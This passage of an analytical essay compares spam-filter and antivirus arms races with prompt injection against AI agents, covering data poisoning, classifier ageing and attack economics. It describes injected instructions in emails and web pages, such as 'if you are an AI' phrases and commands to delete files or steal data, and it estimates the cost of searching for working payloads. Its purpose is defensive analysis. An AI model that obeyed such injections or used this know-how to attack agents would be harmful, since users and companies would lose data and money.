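Dalvi and colleagues also had the filter and the spammers take turns adapting for many rounds. Once spammers used a good word heavily, the filter stopped treating it as a sign of good mail, so the spammers dropped it. The word then became a sign of good mail again, and they went back to it. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, and neither side made lasting progress.

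### What happened at Hotmail

At first, spam was easy to filter. Microsoft trained an early filter on mail that 20 users had labelled by hand, then did not retrain it for many months. Words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam throughout. As more people used filters, spammers learned which words to avoid and which to add.

In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail hid words from filters by replacing ordinary letters with numerical codes that the recipient's mail program displayed as normal text. Legitimate senders rarely use these codes, so filters could treat them as a sign of spam. Microsoft and others began to detect them, and by 2004 the trick had disappeared. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with invisible HTML comments or other tags rose from 7% to 15%. Spammers could do this in many ways, some of which were hard to detect. Prompt injection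 is more like this second trick, because an attacker can word the same request in many ways.

Some filtering techniques worked well on a wide range of Hotmail's past mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of their introduction. Filters trained on recent spam also did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks older.

Other evidence from the same period suggests that spam was not getting harder to filter. The TREC spam track, part of a US government-supported evaluation programme, tested old and new filters on old and new mail. The age of the mail made no material difference to how well the filters performed. If spammers had been making steady progress, the newer mail should have been harder to filter, especially for the older filters.

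Both results can be true because filters in the TREC tests learned the correct label of each message as they went. An old learning method could still work well with fresh examples, but a filter that stopped learning soon fell behind. Spammers may just have been rotating between tricks, as in the repeated game. The Hotmail figures alone can't show whether this happened, because they measure how quickly spam changed, not whether it became harder to recognise.

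### How quickly an old filter fails

The loss from old training data also varied between mailboxes. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, took two people's mail, trained a filter on one month at a time, and tested each version on the most recent month. They measured how often the filter gave a random good message a higher spam score than a random spam message.

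In the first mailbox, this error was 0.02% when the training mail came from the month just before the test. It rose to between 0.1% and 0.2% when the training mail was six or seven months old. In the second mailbox, it rose only from about 0.015% to 0.025% over roughly ten months, and that increase could be due to chance. Martins da Cruz and Cormack concluded that a filter trained on fairly old mail may sometimes remain acceptable. However, each mailbox belonged to a single user, and the test used only one learning method.

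Updating a filter carelessly could do more harm than leaving it alone. When Martins da Cruz and Cormack updated a filter with a mix of new spam and old good mail, it began to block many good messages. It had learned to recognise new messages instead of spam, using clues such as dates and the names of mail servers. Removing these clues largely solved the problem. Meta SecAlign's early training failed in a similar way when the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last.

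The filter also did much better with only the headers, which record how a message was sent, than with only the text. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggest that spammers often rewrote their messages but changed their sending methods much less.

### Which tricks died out and which persisted

Longer studies used SpamAssassin, a free filter with hundreds of published rules, each of which checks for a particular sign of spam. Researchers could run the rules on archived mail to track individual tricks over years. Pu and Webb did this in 2006 and distinguished tricks that died out from those that persisted even though filters could detect them.

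Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 spam messages collected over five years. They classed 51% of the signs as extinct, 31% as persistent and 18% as too irregular to fit either group. Pu and Webb's figures were 48%, 13% and 39%. The similar shares for extinction are weak evidence that the studies agree, because they used different versions of SpamAssassin and Irwin and Friedman had to write their own definitions, as Pu and Webb hadn't published theirs. Irwin and Friedman's definition of extinction also included signs that were consistently absent, so some of the signs they counted as extinct may never have been common.

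*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) tested six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The table shows how common some tricks were before and after SpamAssassin began to detect them.

| Sign of spam | Share of spam before detection | Share after detection |
|---|---|---|
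| Fake Outlook message ID | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer named like a home internet connection | 1% | 7% |
| Sending computer named with four numbers | 2% | 9% |

A spammer could correct a fake ID or an invalid date by changing a program. The names of the sending computers were probably harder to change, because much spam came from ordinary people's computers that criminals had taken over. This fits Martins da Cruz and Cormack's finding that headers were more useful than text. But difficulty can't explain every case, since a spammer could presumably have removed illegal characters from a subject line easily.

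The rules in five of the six versions matched less spam after their release, and the newest had been out for less than a year. For example, the rules of January 2007 were the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Calais Guerra and colleagues think spammers dropped their tricks after noticing that filters had detected them. This is plausible, but developers also write rules for whatever tricks are common at the time, and some of those would have declined from their peak anyway.

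Some spam-filter rules kept working after they were published. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) describes one that looked for an unusual format in the marker separating the parts of an email. It matched 17% of the spam in a large collection from January 2004 to May 2005, and no legitimate mail. This rule was chosen to show that successful rules can last, so it isn't typical. Spammers may not have known that their software left this trace, or may not have been able to change it.

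Spammers could also return to old tricks. SpamAssassin's developers removed rules that no longer seemed useful, and in 2010 Calais Guerra and colleagues found a rise in the share of spam that the 2007 rules matched best. They suggest that spammers had gone back to tricks that the newest version no longer detected well. Language models have so far done better against old attacks. GPT-5.6, for example, resisted all the attacks people had written for the 2025 competition.

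Securelist's *Spam and phishing reports* describe how spammers tried new kinds of attachment in 2007, including PDF and MP3 files, but went back to more conventional messages after finding them ineffective.

The longest of these studies, *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013), analysed 5.1 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013. HTML pages became common and then declined after 2009, until plain text made up more than 80% of the spam in early 2013. Links became less common until 2011, then increased sharply. Long lists of copied recipients mostly disappeared, perhaps because filters and readers had started treating them as a sign of spam. The most common topic changed from business news to account notices, many of which imitated messages from social networks.

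Wang and colleagues conclude that spam was becoming more sophisticated. For example, they note that the average message passed through two computers on its way to the recipient in 1998 and almost eight in 2013. But they didn't measure whether filters found the later messages harder to detect, and legitimate mail may also have taken longer routes by then. Their archive also had unusually few messages with images attached. The share never reached 5%, whereas Securelist found pictures attached to 23.9% of the spam it examined. Together, the long-run studies show plenty of change but don't establish that spammers gained a lasting advantage.

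### Retraining on users' reports

Hotmail kept its filters current by asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day whether a message they had received was spam. By 2007, Microsoft could train a new filter from scratch in about an hour, even on more than a million messages. A large provider could therefore use reports from the first recipients of new spam to protect its other users.

Spammers used the same services to test their messages. They opened accounts, sent themselves different versions until one got through, and watched those accounts during a mailing to see whether the filter had started blocking it. They also submitted false reports. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes spammers who used programs to control large numbers of hijacked webmail accounts and mark incoming spam as "not spam". The filter then learned from these false labels, so the spammers'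 computers could keep sending for longer.

This is a form of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples that a classifier learns from. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) lists data poisoning among the main types of attack on classifiers. In the form Bursztein had seen most often, the attacker tries to shift the boundary between what the classifier accepts and rejects.

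Poisoning can also make a filter block legitimate email. In experiments on SpamBayes, an open-source filter, attackers who controlled 1% of the training messages could make it unusable. They filled those messages with dictionary words, so the filter began to treat ordinary language as a sign of spam. A provider therefore has to decide which reports to trust, and retraining faster gives it less time to check them.

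Developers who retrain language models on reported injections would face the same problem and would also get fewer useful reports. People can see the spam that reaches them, but the user in the email example saw only a summary with the deadline missing and had no reason to report anything. An injection that hides its effects can therefore keep working for longer than easily recognised spam.

### Spam written by language models

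Language models have made it easy to reword messages, which weakens filters that rely on clumsy or repetitive writing. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) reviews several recent studies of this problem. Brissett and Wall (2025) found that filters trained on human-written phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, became less accurate on versions written by language models. Wang (2025) built a phishing generator that evaded business email filters 99% of the time in one experimental set-up, though this doesn't mean that 99% of such emails reach people's inboxes.

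Language models can also act as filters. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, which newer models have since replaced, and found that they could reach 95% accuracy. Accuracy can be misleading when most mail is legitimate. GPT-4o classified 89.9% of English emails correctly, but only 32% of the messages it flagged were phishing. Results also varied by language. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English and 30.6% in Bangla.

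These language-model filters were open to attack too. Rewording the email, changing its language or adding a prompt injection succeeded between 10% and 40% of the time. A phishing email can include instructions to let it through, and a language model may follow them, whereas Naive Bayes can only count the words.

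## How antivirus detection aged, and why perfect detection is impossible

Antivirus software sorts programs much as a spam filter sorts messages, and its developers also face people who keep changing what they send. Researchers have tracked the decline of malware detectors for longer and in more detail than that of spam filters. A mathematical proof also shows that no detector can be perfect, though it has less bearing on prompt injection than it might seem to.

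### From signatures to machine learning

The oldest method is signature matching. An analyst finds a sequence of bytes that occurs in a particular piece of malware but not in ordinary programs, and the antivirus software searches files for it. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes an imaginary virus whose copies all began with the line 1234567, so a modified run command could refuse to run any file that started that way. An attacker who knew about the check could get past it by changing the line to 123456.

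Virus writers learned to automate such changes. An encrypted virus scrambles most of its code with a different key in each copy, so a signature can match only the short decryption routine. A polymorphic virus varies that routine too. A metamorphic virus rewrites all its code in each copy but still does the same thing. Cohen had already sketched a simple virus of this kind, which scattered random, useless statements among the ones it needed. Attackers can also repack old malware by compressing or encrypting it and adding code that unpacks it when it runs, which produces a new file with little effort.

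Antivirus companies responded with methods that don't need an exact match. Heuristics are rules about suspicious features, such as code that is mostly encrypted. Behaviour monitoring tracks what a program does when it runs, because repacked malware still has to carry out its harmful actions. Machine learning models are trained on large collections of labelled files to recognise combinations of features typical of malware. Products now combine these methods. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatures are used for known threats, while heuristics and machine learning are meant to catch new or altered ones.

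Cohen recognised early on that a program's behaviour would not reliably identify a virus either, because viruses use the same operating system services as legitimate programs. Software could raise an alarm when a program performs a rare operation too often, but an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. An injected instruction to mark an email as read is hard to detect for the same reason, since users legitimately request that action too.

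### Cohen's proof

Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof that no program can identify every virus without error appears in the 1984 text, and Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) presented the theory in a journal. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly returns either "virus" or "not a virus".
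2. Write a program, C, that contains a copy of D and runs it on C itself.
3. Write C so that it does nothing if D returns "virus", and infects another program if D returns "not a virus".
4. If D returns "virus", C never infects anything. C is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
5. If D returns "not a virus", C infects another program. C is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.
6. D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

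A defender could add C to the detector as a special case, but someone could then write a new C that contains the new detector. Cohen's argument therefore shows that every detector makes at least one mistake, though not always the same one. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) describes a second classic result, that there are viruses no error-free detector can detect.

The proof rules out a detector that always gives an answer and is right about every possible program. It doesn't establish how many programs a detector must get wrong, or how likely anyone is to encounter one. Flagging every program would catch every virus and flagging none would avoid all false alarms, but a useful detector must flag only some. Cohen suggested accepting some missed viruses and some false alarms to catch a large number of viruses. He pointed out that a detector exists for any particular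 virus, although some virus can get past any particular detector. A detector can also leave difficult cases undecided, and the computer can refuse to run those programs.

Cohen's result doesn't transfer directly to a language model, because the model's job is to keep to its user's instructions, and it can often do that without classifying every text correctly. An email assistant that summarises each message and takes no other action can treat malicious and honest emails alike. The proof also depends on a program that runs the detector and does the opposite of its verdict. An email causes harm only through the model's response, and for a fixed model with a limit on output length, anyone can learn that response by running the model.

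The proof does matter when an agent has to judge software. If a user tells a coding agent to install a package only if it is safe, no training can make the agent right about every possible package. When the task depends on believing an email, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem about claims the agent can't check is more relevant.

### Up-to-date products and new malware

A detector can be far from perfect and still be useful, so its failure rate matters in practice. In *CloudAV*, Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008) tested ten antivirus products on 7,220 malware samples collected over the year to November 2007. They updated every product the day after the collection ended, then compared its performance on older and newer samples. The table shows the average for a single product and the result when all ten checked each file.

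| Malware collected in the last | One product | Ten products |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 82% | 98% |
| Three months | 73.9% | 96.7% |
| Month | 63.1% | 95.0% |
| Week | 59.6% | 94.4% |
| Day | 52% | 88% |

Detection fell for newer files because the products' makers had had less time to find and analyse them. Users failing to update can't explain the fall, since the products had the latest signatures. Oberheide and colleagues also ran a year of archived McAfee updates against the collection. For the 5,147 samples that an update eventually caught, the average delay between discovery and detection was about 48 days. That average excludes malware that McAfee was still missing at the end.

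Using several products helped because they missed different files. Three together caught 84.8% of the past week's malware on average, and adding the other seven raised that by less than ten percentage points. But a system that acts on any product's alarm also acts on all their false alarms. During a trial in a university's computer labs, several products flagged a legitimate tool that an administrator was using to control machines remotely.

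The system also kept a copy of every file it had checked and a record of which computers had run it. When a later update flagged an old file as malware, administrators could find the computers it had infected. This doesn't prevent the first infections, but it shortens the time they go unnoticed. A company could do something similar with the emails and web pages that its agents have read.

### Why random splits made classifiers look better

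The products in that test were a day old. To find out how a detector performs without updates, researchers have to train it on old samples and test it on later ones. For years, most instead split their samples at random, often using ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data, tests on the remaining tenth, and repeats until every tenth has served as the test. Malware comes in families of similar variants, so a random split usually puts relatives of the test samples into the training set, including some that may not have existed when the test samples appeared.

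Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this mattered. They took 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, of which about 10% were malware, and reproduced two well-known classifiers. DREBIN looks for features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid looks for patterns in how an app calls Android's built-in functions. The measure was the F1 score:

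F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged apps that are malware, and recall is the share of malware that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1 on both.

| Training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

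Only the last row corresponds to how people use a detector. Pendlebury and colleagues turned this into a rule:

time(*s*) < time(*t*) for every training sample *s* and test sample *t*

They added two more conditions. Harmless and malicious apps have to come from the same period, or the classifier may learn to distinguish them by date, as Martins da Cruz and Cormack's spam filter did. The test set also needs a realistic share of malware. After training on data that was 90% malware, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 on later apps when 90% of them were malware, but 0.30 when 10% were. The first score was higher because there were fewer harmless apps to flag by mistake, not because MaMaDroid recognised malware any better. A test of prompt-injection filters in which half the emails are attacks could mislead in the same way.

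To compare classifiers that age at different rates, Pendlebury and colleagues averaged the score over the whole test period. If *f*(*k*) is the score in month *k* and there are *N* months, the average is

AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ (from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1) [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2

By this measure, a third classifier, which applied deep learning to DREBIN's features, did best over two years, with a score of 0.64. But DREBIN did better for the first few months, so a company that retrains often might still prefer DREBIN.

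Retraining recovered much of the loss without requiring a label for every app. Each month, Pendlebury and colleagues labelled the 1% of new apps about which DREBIN was least certain and retrained it. This took 709 labels over two years and raised the average F1 from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 apps raised it only to 0.82. But the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that classifiers may perform unevenly over time even with retraining.

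### Noticing that a classifier has aged

A company that waits for its detector's accuracy to fall will usually act too late, because it can't measure accuracy until someone has worked out which files were malicious. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) therefore looks for changes in the incoming files. Concept drift is change over time in the data that a model has to classify.

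Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, proposed a way to recognise an ageing model before its performance drops. When the classifier labels a new file, Transcend compares the file with earlier examples that have the same label. Each example has a score, α, for how unusual it is within its group. If α* is the new file's score, then

*p* = (number of examples with α ≥ α*) / (number of examples)

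Suppose the classifier labels an app harmless and *p* is 0.02. Only 2% of the known harmless apps are as unusual as this one, so the label deserves little trust. If *p* is below a chosen threshold, Transcend sets the app aside for closer inspection.

In *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, Jordaney (2019) reports that the DREBIN classifier caught 92% of malware in a test on apps from the same collection as its training data, which dated from 2010 to 2012. It caught only 36% of the malware among 9,000 apps from a second collection, which ran to 2014. When Transcend set aside 2,627 of these apps, DREBIN caught 76% of the malware among the rest.

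That 76% is less impressive than it sounds, because the apps set aside included 2,386 of the 4,500 malicious ones, and someone would have to examine them. Still, the classifier had labelled all 2,386 harmless. After Jordaney added the set-aside apps to the training data with correct labels, the classifier caught 94% of the malware in a new batch.

This test made ageing unusually easy to spot. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transcending Transcend* that joining two separate collections produced a much more sudden change than normally occurs. They trained DREBIN on apps from 2014 and tested improved versions of Transcend on apps from the next four years. Without Transcend, the classifier became worse than random guessing within a year. Two of the improved versions kept its F1 score above 0.8 for two years on the apps they didn't set aside.

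They set aside about 26 apps a day, fewer than the 80 that an average company could label by hand, according to an earlier estimate. But the test used only a sample from an archive of millions of apps, so a detector covering the whole archive would need far more labelling by hand. Barbero and colleagues also tried using DREBIN's own confidence to decide which apps to set aside, but this barely helped, since a classifier can be confidently wrong about malware unlike any it has seen.

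Even good warning signs that a classifier is losing accuracy don't work equally well for all malware. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) periodically retrained classifiers on two-month windows of data. Accuracy stayed around 98% for four malware families but fell to 60% in the middle of the year for a fifth, wacatac. None of the measures of change the paper tested reliably predicted such drops across families.

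### Measurements from 2025

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compiled the longest record so far in *LAMDA*, with more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. They trained four kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014. The table shows results for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and did best on apps from the training period.

| Test period | F1 score | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
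|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

False alarms became slightly rarer as the detector got worse, so its users might have thought it was improving. Its scores recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2022 before falling again in 2024. On an older collection, the same method's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.67 within a year, then stayed at about that level for four more years.

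A detector may hardly age over a few months. Joyce and colleagues trained LightGBM on a year of files for Windows, Android and other systems, then tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. It caught 94.5% of the malware while flagging 1% of the harmless files. Most of the new malware came from families already in the training data.

The classifier did worse on unfamiliar files. Joyce and colleagues used a combined measure of precision and recall for which 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.997 on the ordinary test, 0.90 on malware from 75 families missing from the training data, and 0.57 on 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. This measure falls when malware is rare in the test set, which accounts for some of the drop. But malware was even rarer in the test of new families, so the files that had evaded the antivirus products were harder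 to recognise than the new families.

All these figures probably overstate how well detectors work, because the labels in these large collections come from antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues, for example, counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it on a later scan, and as harmless if none did. Malware that every product still missed therefore counted as harmless. Tests built from reported prompt injections similarly leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

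### What "antivirus is dead" meant

In May 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice president at the antivirus company Symantec, told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus "is dead". PBS reported Dye's estimate that antivirus let through about 55% of attacks. Dye then told Hackett (2014), in *No, anti-virus software isn’t dead (yet)*, that he meant antivirus alone was no longer enough. Symantec had a commercial reason to say so, because its antivirus revenue was falling and it was about to sell new services for detecting and responding to intrusions.

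PBS also cited a report by RedSocks, a Dutch malware-detection company, that antivirus software had missed more than 25% of malicious files in early 2014. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dye, because RedSocks counted files and he counted attacks. Neither figure gives the share of targets that antivirus protected, since a single file may reach one company or a million homes.

Antivirus has remained useful because so much malware is repetitive. Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 malware families in their collection, and 12 of them accounted for 34% of the malicious files. A product that recognises common families can stop a great deal of malware, even if it misses files written for a particular target. It also keeps attackers from reusing old files.

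### Testing on the future

The main lesson for testing is to train on older data and test on newer data. As recently as November 2026, *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* cited "temporal snooping", the use of future data in training, as a common pitfall.

Many published results on prompt injection come from testing newer models on older attacks, which is the wrong way round. Developers who replay the attacks of 2025 on the models of 2026 are repeating the setup in the middle row of Pendlebury and colleagues' table, where a classifier trained on later apps had to recognise earlier ones. The classifier, DREBIN, scored 0.76 in that setup but 0.58 on apps newer than its training data. A better test would keep a model unchanged, collect attacks written after its training ended, and report its resistance month by month. Models with published weights suit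 this well, because they remain available after their developers have replaced them.

Such a test would still be easier to withstand than an adaptive attack. Android malware writers in 2015 were trying to get past app stores and commercial products, and few had any reason to care about DREBIN. Its score fell because malware in general had changed. An attacker who targets a particular model can look for its weaknesses directly, as Nasr and colleagues did.

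## What it costs an attacker to adapt

Attackers who want money adapt to a defence only when they expect to profit from it. Researchers have worked out in some detail what spammers and malware writers spent and earned, but they still have to assume many of the figures for prompt injection.

### When an attack pays

As before, an attack pays when *n* × *p* × *V* > *F* + *n* × *c*, where *n* is the number of targets, *p* the chance of success at each, *V* the value of a success, *F* the search cost and *c* the delivery cost per target. Dividing both sides by *n* × *p*, the expected number of successes, gives the amount that each success has to be worth:

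*V* > *c*/*p* + *F*/(*n* × *p*)

The attacker's cost per success has two parts, the cost of delivering payloads and the cost of searching for one that works. The search cost per success shrinks as the attacker reaches more targets. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a payload that works on one person's assistant will often work on another's, and the attacker can reuse the result of one search. If each assistant had its own weaknesses, the attacker would need a new search for each one.

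The number of targets also depends on how fast defenders react. If an attacker reaches *m* targets a day and the provider blocks the payload after *T* days, then *n* = *m* × *T*. Blocking it after one day instead of ten makes the search cost per success ten times higher. The attacker then has to find a new payload, which usually costs less than the original *F*.

| Defence | Main effect on the attacker's sum |
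|---|---|
| Training the model | Lowers *p* and raises *F* |
| Adding a filter | Lowers *p* and raises *F* |
| Hiding the model's reasoning and scores | Raises *F* |
| Closing accounts that attackers use to rehearse | Raises *F* |
| Making it harder for strangers to send messages | Raises *c* |
| Blocking a payload soon after its first use | Lowers *n* |
| Limiting what the agent can do | Lowers *V* |

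### Spam and its thin margins

Early spammers could deliver a message for about $0.0001, according to the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley (2012). At that price, one $50 sale would pay for half a million messages.

Sales later became much rarer than that. Linden's *Has the Spam War Been Won?* cites a 2003 estimate that 0.005% of spam messages, or one in 20,000, got a response. In 2008, researchers infiltrated Storm, a large network of hijacked computers, and sent people who clicked on its spam to harmless copies of the advertised websites. About 350 million messages for an online pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases. Linden attributes the fall to spam filters. They probably explain much of it, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, and the second comes from one set of campaigns.

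The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or just under $100 each. Hiring someone to send that much spam would have cost about $28,000, at roughly $80 per million messages, or about ten times the revenue. The spammer would also have had to share the revenue with the pharmacy. Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, presumably because its operators used their own hijacked machines instead of paying the retail price.

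Spam's profit margins are so thin that a small added cost can make it unprofitable. At least one operator rented out hijacked computers for $3 a month each. A spammer who kept half the revenue from each sale would have had to send about 770,000 messages from one of these computers to cover a month's rent, and would have lost money if mail providers blocked it sooner.

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to stop programs from opening accounts, had a similar effect. Spammers paid people to solve them, and competition cut the price from nearly $10 per thousand to $1. Even at the lower price, CAPTCHAs would add $10 to the cost of a million messages if each account could send 100 messages before the provider closed it. Storm's pharmacy spam brought in only about $7.80 per million messages.

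Rao and Reiley estimated that spam earned spammers and the merchants they advertised about $200 million a year, and cost everyone else about $20 billion. A barely profitable attack can therefore do a great deal of damage, so a defence can be worth far more than the attackers it stops would have earned.

### Malware that changed every few days

Malware writers could pay specialists to infect computers for them. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues (2011) infiltrated four of these services for up to six months. They wrote programs that imitated the services' downloaders and collected more than a million downloads, containing 9,153 different files. The services charged between $100 and $180 to install a program on a thousand computers in the countries most in demand, such as the United States and Britain, and as little as $7 in the least popular. Of the 20 most common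 malware families at the time, 12 used pay-per-install services.

In August 2010, malware suppliers repacked the average family at least once every 11 days, and the ten families that Caballero and colleagues downloaded most often every 6.5 days. They repacked one fake antivirus program more than twice a day and left another family unchanged all month. One service repacked its downloader automatically on request, so 27 requests produced 27 different files. Specialists sold packing software, so malware writers didn't need to know how packing worked.

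Attackers replace exploits much less often. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, and writing a new one can take a lot of skilled work. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) examined attacks on more than a million computers and found that an exploit lasted two years before attackers replaced it. For each version of a program, the great majority of attacks used a single flaw. How soon new exploits arrived depended on how often the software was updated, not on how long people had known about the flaw. A later version of the model, *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021), argues that attackers put off developing an exploit because the initial cost is high.

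Attackers adapt prompt injections in both ways. Rewording a payload that already works, as one competitor in the 2025 contest did dozens of times, is like repacking. Inventing a new kind of deception, such as a fake chain of thought, takes more effort and is more like writing an exploit. Training a model to resist particular wordings only forces attackers to reword their payloads. If training defeats a whole type of deception, they have to invent a new one, unless an AI system can do it for them.

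### The price of a working payload

The swarm of attacking agents that Kurakin and colleagues built gives a rough idea of how many queries a search takes. If it broke scenarios at a steady rate, its results after 320 queries imply about 140 queries per success against Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 770 against Gemini 4 Argon. If we assume that each query costs $0.50, including both the attacking model and a rehearsal on a copy of the target, a working payload would cost about $70 for Flash and $385 for Argon. The real price depends heavily on how much text the agents read and write. At the assumed price, Argon would cost more than five times as much to break, but a hobbyist could still afford it.

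A cheaper attacking model doesn't necessarily make the search cheaper. Argon needed about 1,100 queries per success against a copy of itself, judging by the first 150 queries in each scenario. The downloadable models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 needed roughly 4,900. They would save money only if each query cost less than about a fifth as much. Part of that cost is running the target, which is the same whichever model attacks it. The weaker models may also be unable to break the harder scenarios, however much the attacker spends.

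Attackers save more queries by reusing strategies that worked before. When the Argon swarm could add its successful strategies to a shared store, the implied number of queries needed to break Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from about 140 to 50. An attacker who moves from one victim to the next can build a similar collection, and could sell it to others.

Jain and colleagues found that payloads often fail on a different model. A mass attacker would therefore do best to test payloads on a widely used model, where there are more targets, and accept a lower success rate elsewhere. This gives users of less common models some protection, provided those models aren't much easier to break.

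Hiding the target's reasoning only moderately increases the number of queries an attacker needs. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked a copy of itself, it needed about 300 queries per success if it could read the target's reasoning and 480 if it couldn't. The attacking swarm received a score after every attempt in both cases.

A provider can make rehearsal more expensive by closing accounts that send suspicious text. Suppose it closes an account after ten queries and a new one costs $5 (again, both figures are assumptions). This would add $0.50 to each query and double the cost of the search. If specialists learned to open accounts for a few cents, as they did with CAPTCHAs, the added cost would nearly disappear. Closing accounts also can't stop anyone from rehearsing on a model with published weights.

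### A mass attack and a single target

Consider an attacker who emails a payload to 100 million addresses. The search takes 770 queries and costs $385, and delivery costs $8,000 at the 2008 price of $80 per million messages. Assume that 10% of the messages get past spam filters, that an agent running the right model reads 5% of those, and that the payload works on 2% of these agents. The attacker succeeds 10,000 times, at $0.84 each. The table shows how three changes would affect these figures.

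| Change | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | $0.84 |
| The search costs ten times as much | 10,000 | $1.19 |
| The payload works on 0.2% of agents | 1,000 | $8.39 |
| The provider blocks the payload after 1% of the messages | 100 | $4.65 |

For an attack of this size, making the search harder has little effect on the attacker's cost per success, and lowering the success rate raises it much more. Blocking the attack quickly raises that cost less than lowering the success rate does, but it spares far more victims.

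An attacker still has to turn a success into money. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley explains why this is hard. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves who have stolen a bank password need "money mules", who receive the money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the shortage of mules limits thefts more than the shortage of passwords does. If our attacker could turn only one success in 100 into money, each payout would have to bring in $84, or $839 after training had cut the success rate to 0.2%.

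Suppose someone attacks a single company whose agent pays invoices. The attacker spends $20,000 learning how the agent works and which suppliers the company uses, and another $2,500 on 5,000 queries. If the payload has a 10% chance of success, the theft has to be worth $225,000 for the attacker to break even on average. If training cuts that chance to 1%, the theft has to be worth $2.25 million.

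But the attacker may be able to try more than once. Twenty different payloads, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would give an 18% chance that at least one works, and the break-even value would fall to about $124,000. The company can prevent repeated attempts by noticing the early failures. It could also require a person to approve any payment over $10,000. If the attacker could steal no more than that, the attack would lose money even if it were certain to work.

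### What attackers have tried so far

Google looked for real injections in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages each. Its researchers searched for phrases such as "if you are an AI", had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless pages about prompt injection, including research papers and security articles.

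Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an instruction to change the tone of the assistant's replies. Some website owners told assistants to add useful context to their summaries, and others tried to get assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Some tried to keep AI agents away, one by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data and some instructions to delete the user's files. These were crude, and the people who wrote them mostly seemed to be experimenting. Attackers had not used the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025 at scale.

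The cost model helps explain this pattern. A business that puts an injection on its own website pays almost nothing for delivery and doesn't need a money mule, because its profit comes from ordinary customers, so the injection can be profitable even if it very rarely works. Someone who steals data still has to find a way to profit from it.

Google's scan probably makes attackers look less skilled than they are. It began by searching for well-known phrases, but the adaptive payloads that got past filters in the tests by Nasr and colleagues tended to look like routine company messages. The archive also leaves out private emails and most social media. Google published no total, so the scan doesn't establish how common injections are, but it does show that malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects them to become more numerous and more sophisticated as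 attackers automate their work with AI agents.

The security company Forcepoint published evidence of real injection attacks in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that by August criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Such tools could spread the cost of the skilled work over many buyers, as packing software did for malware.

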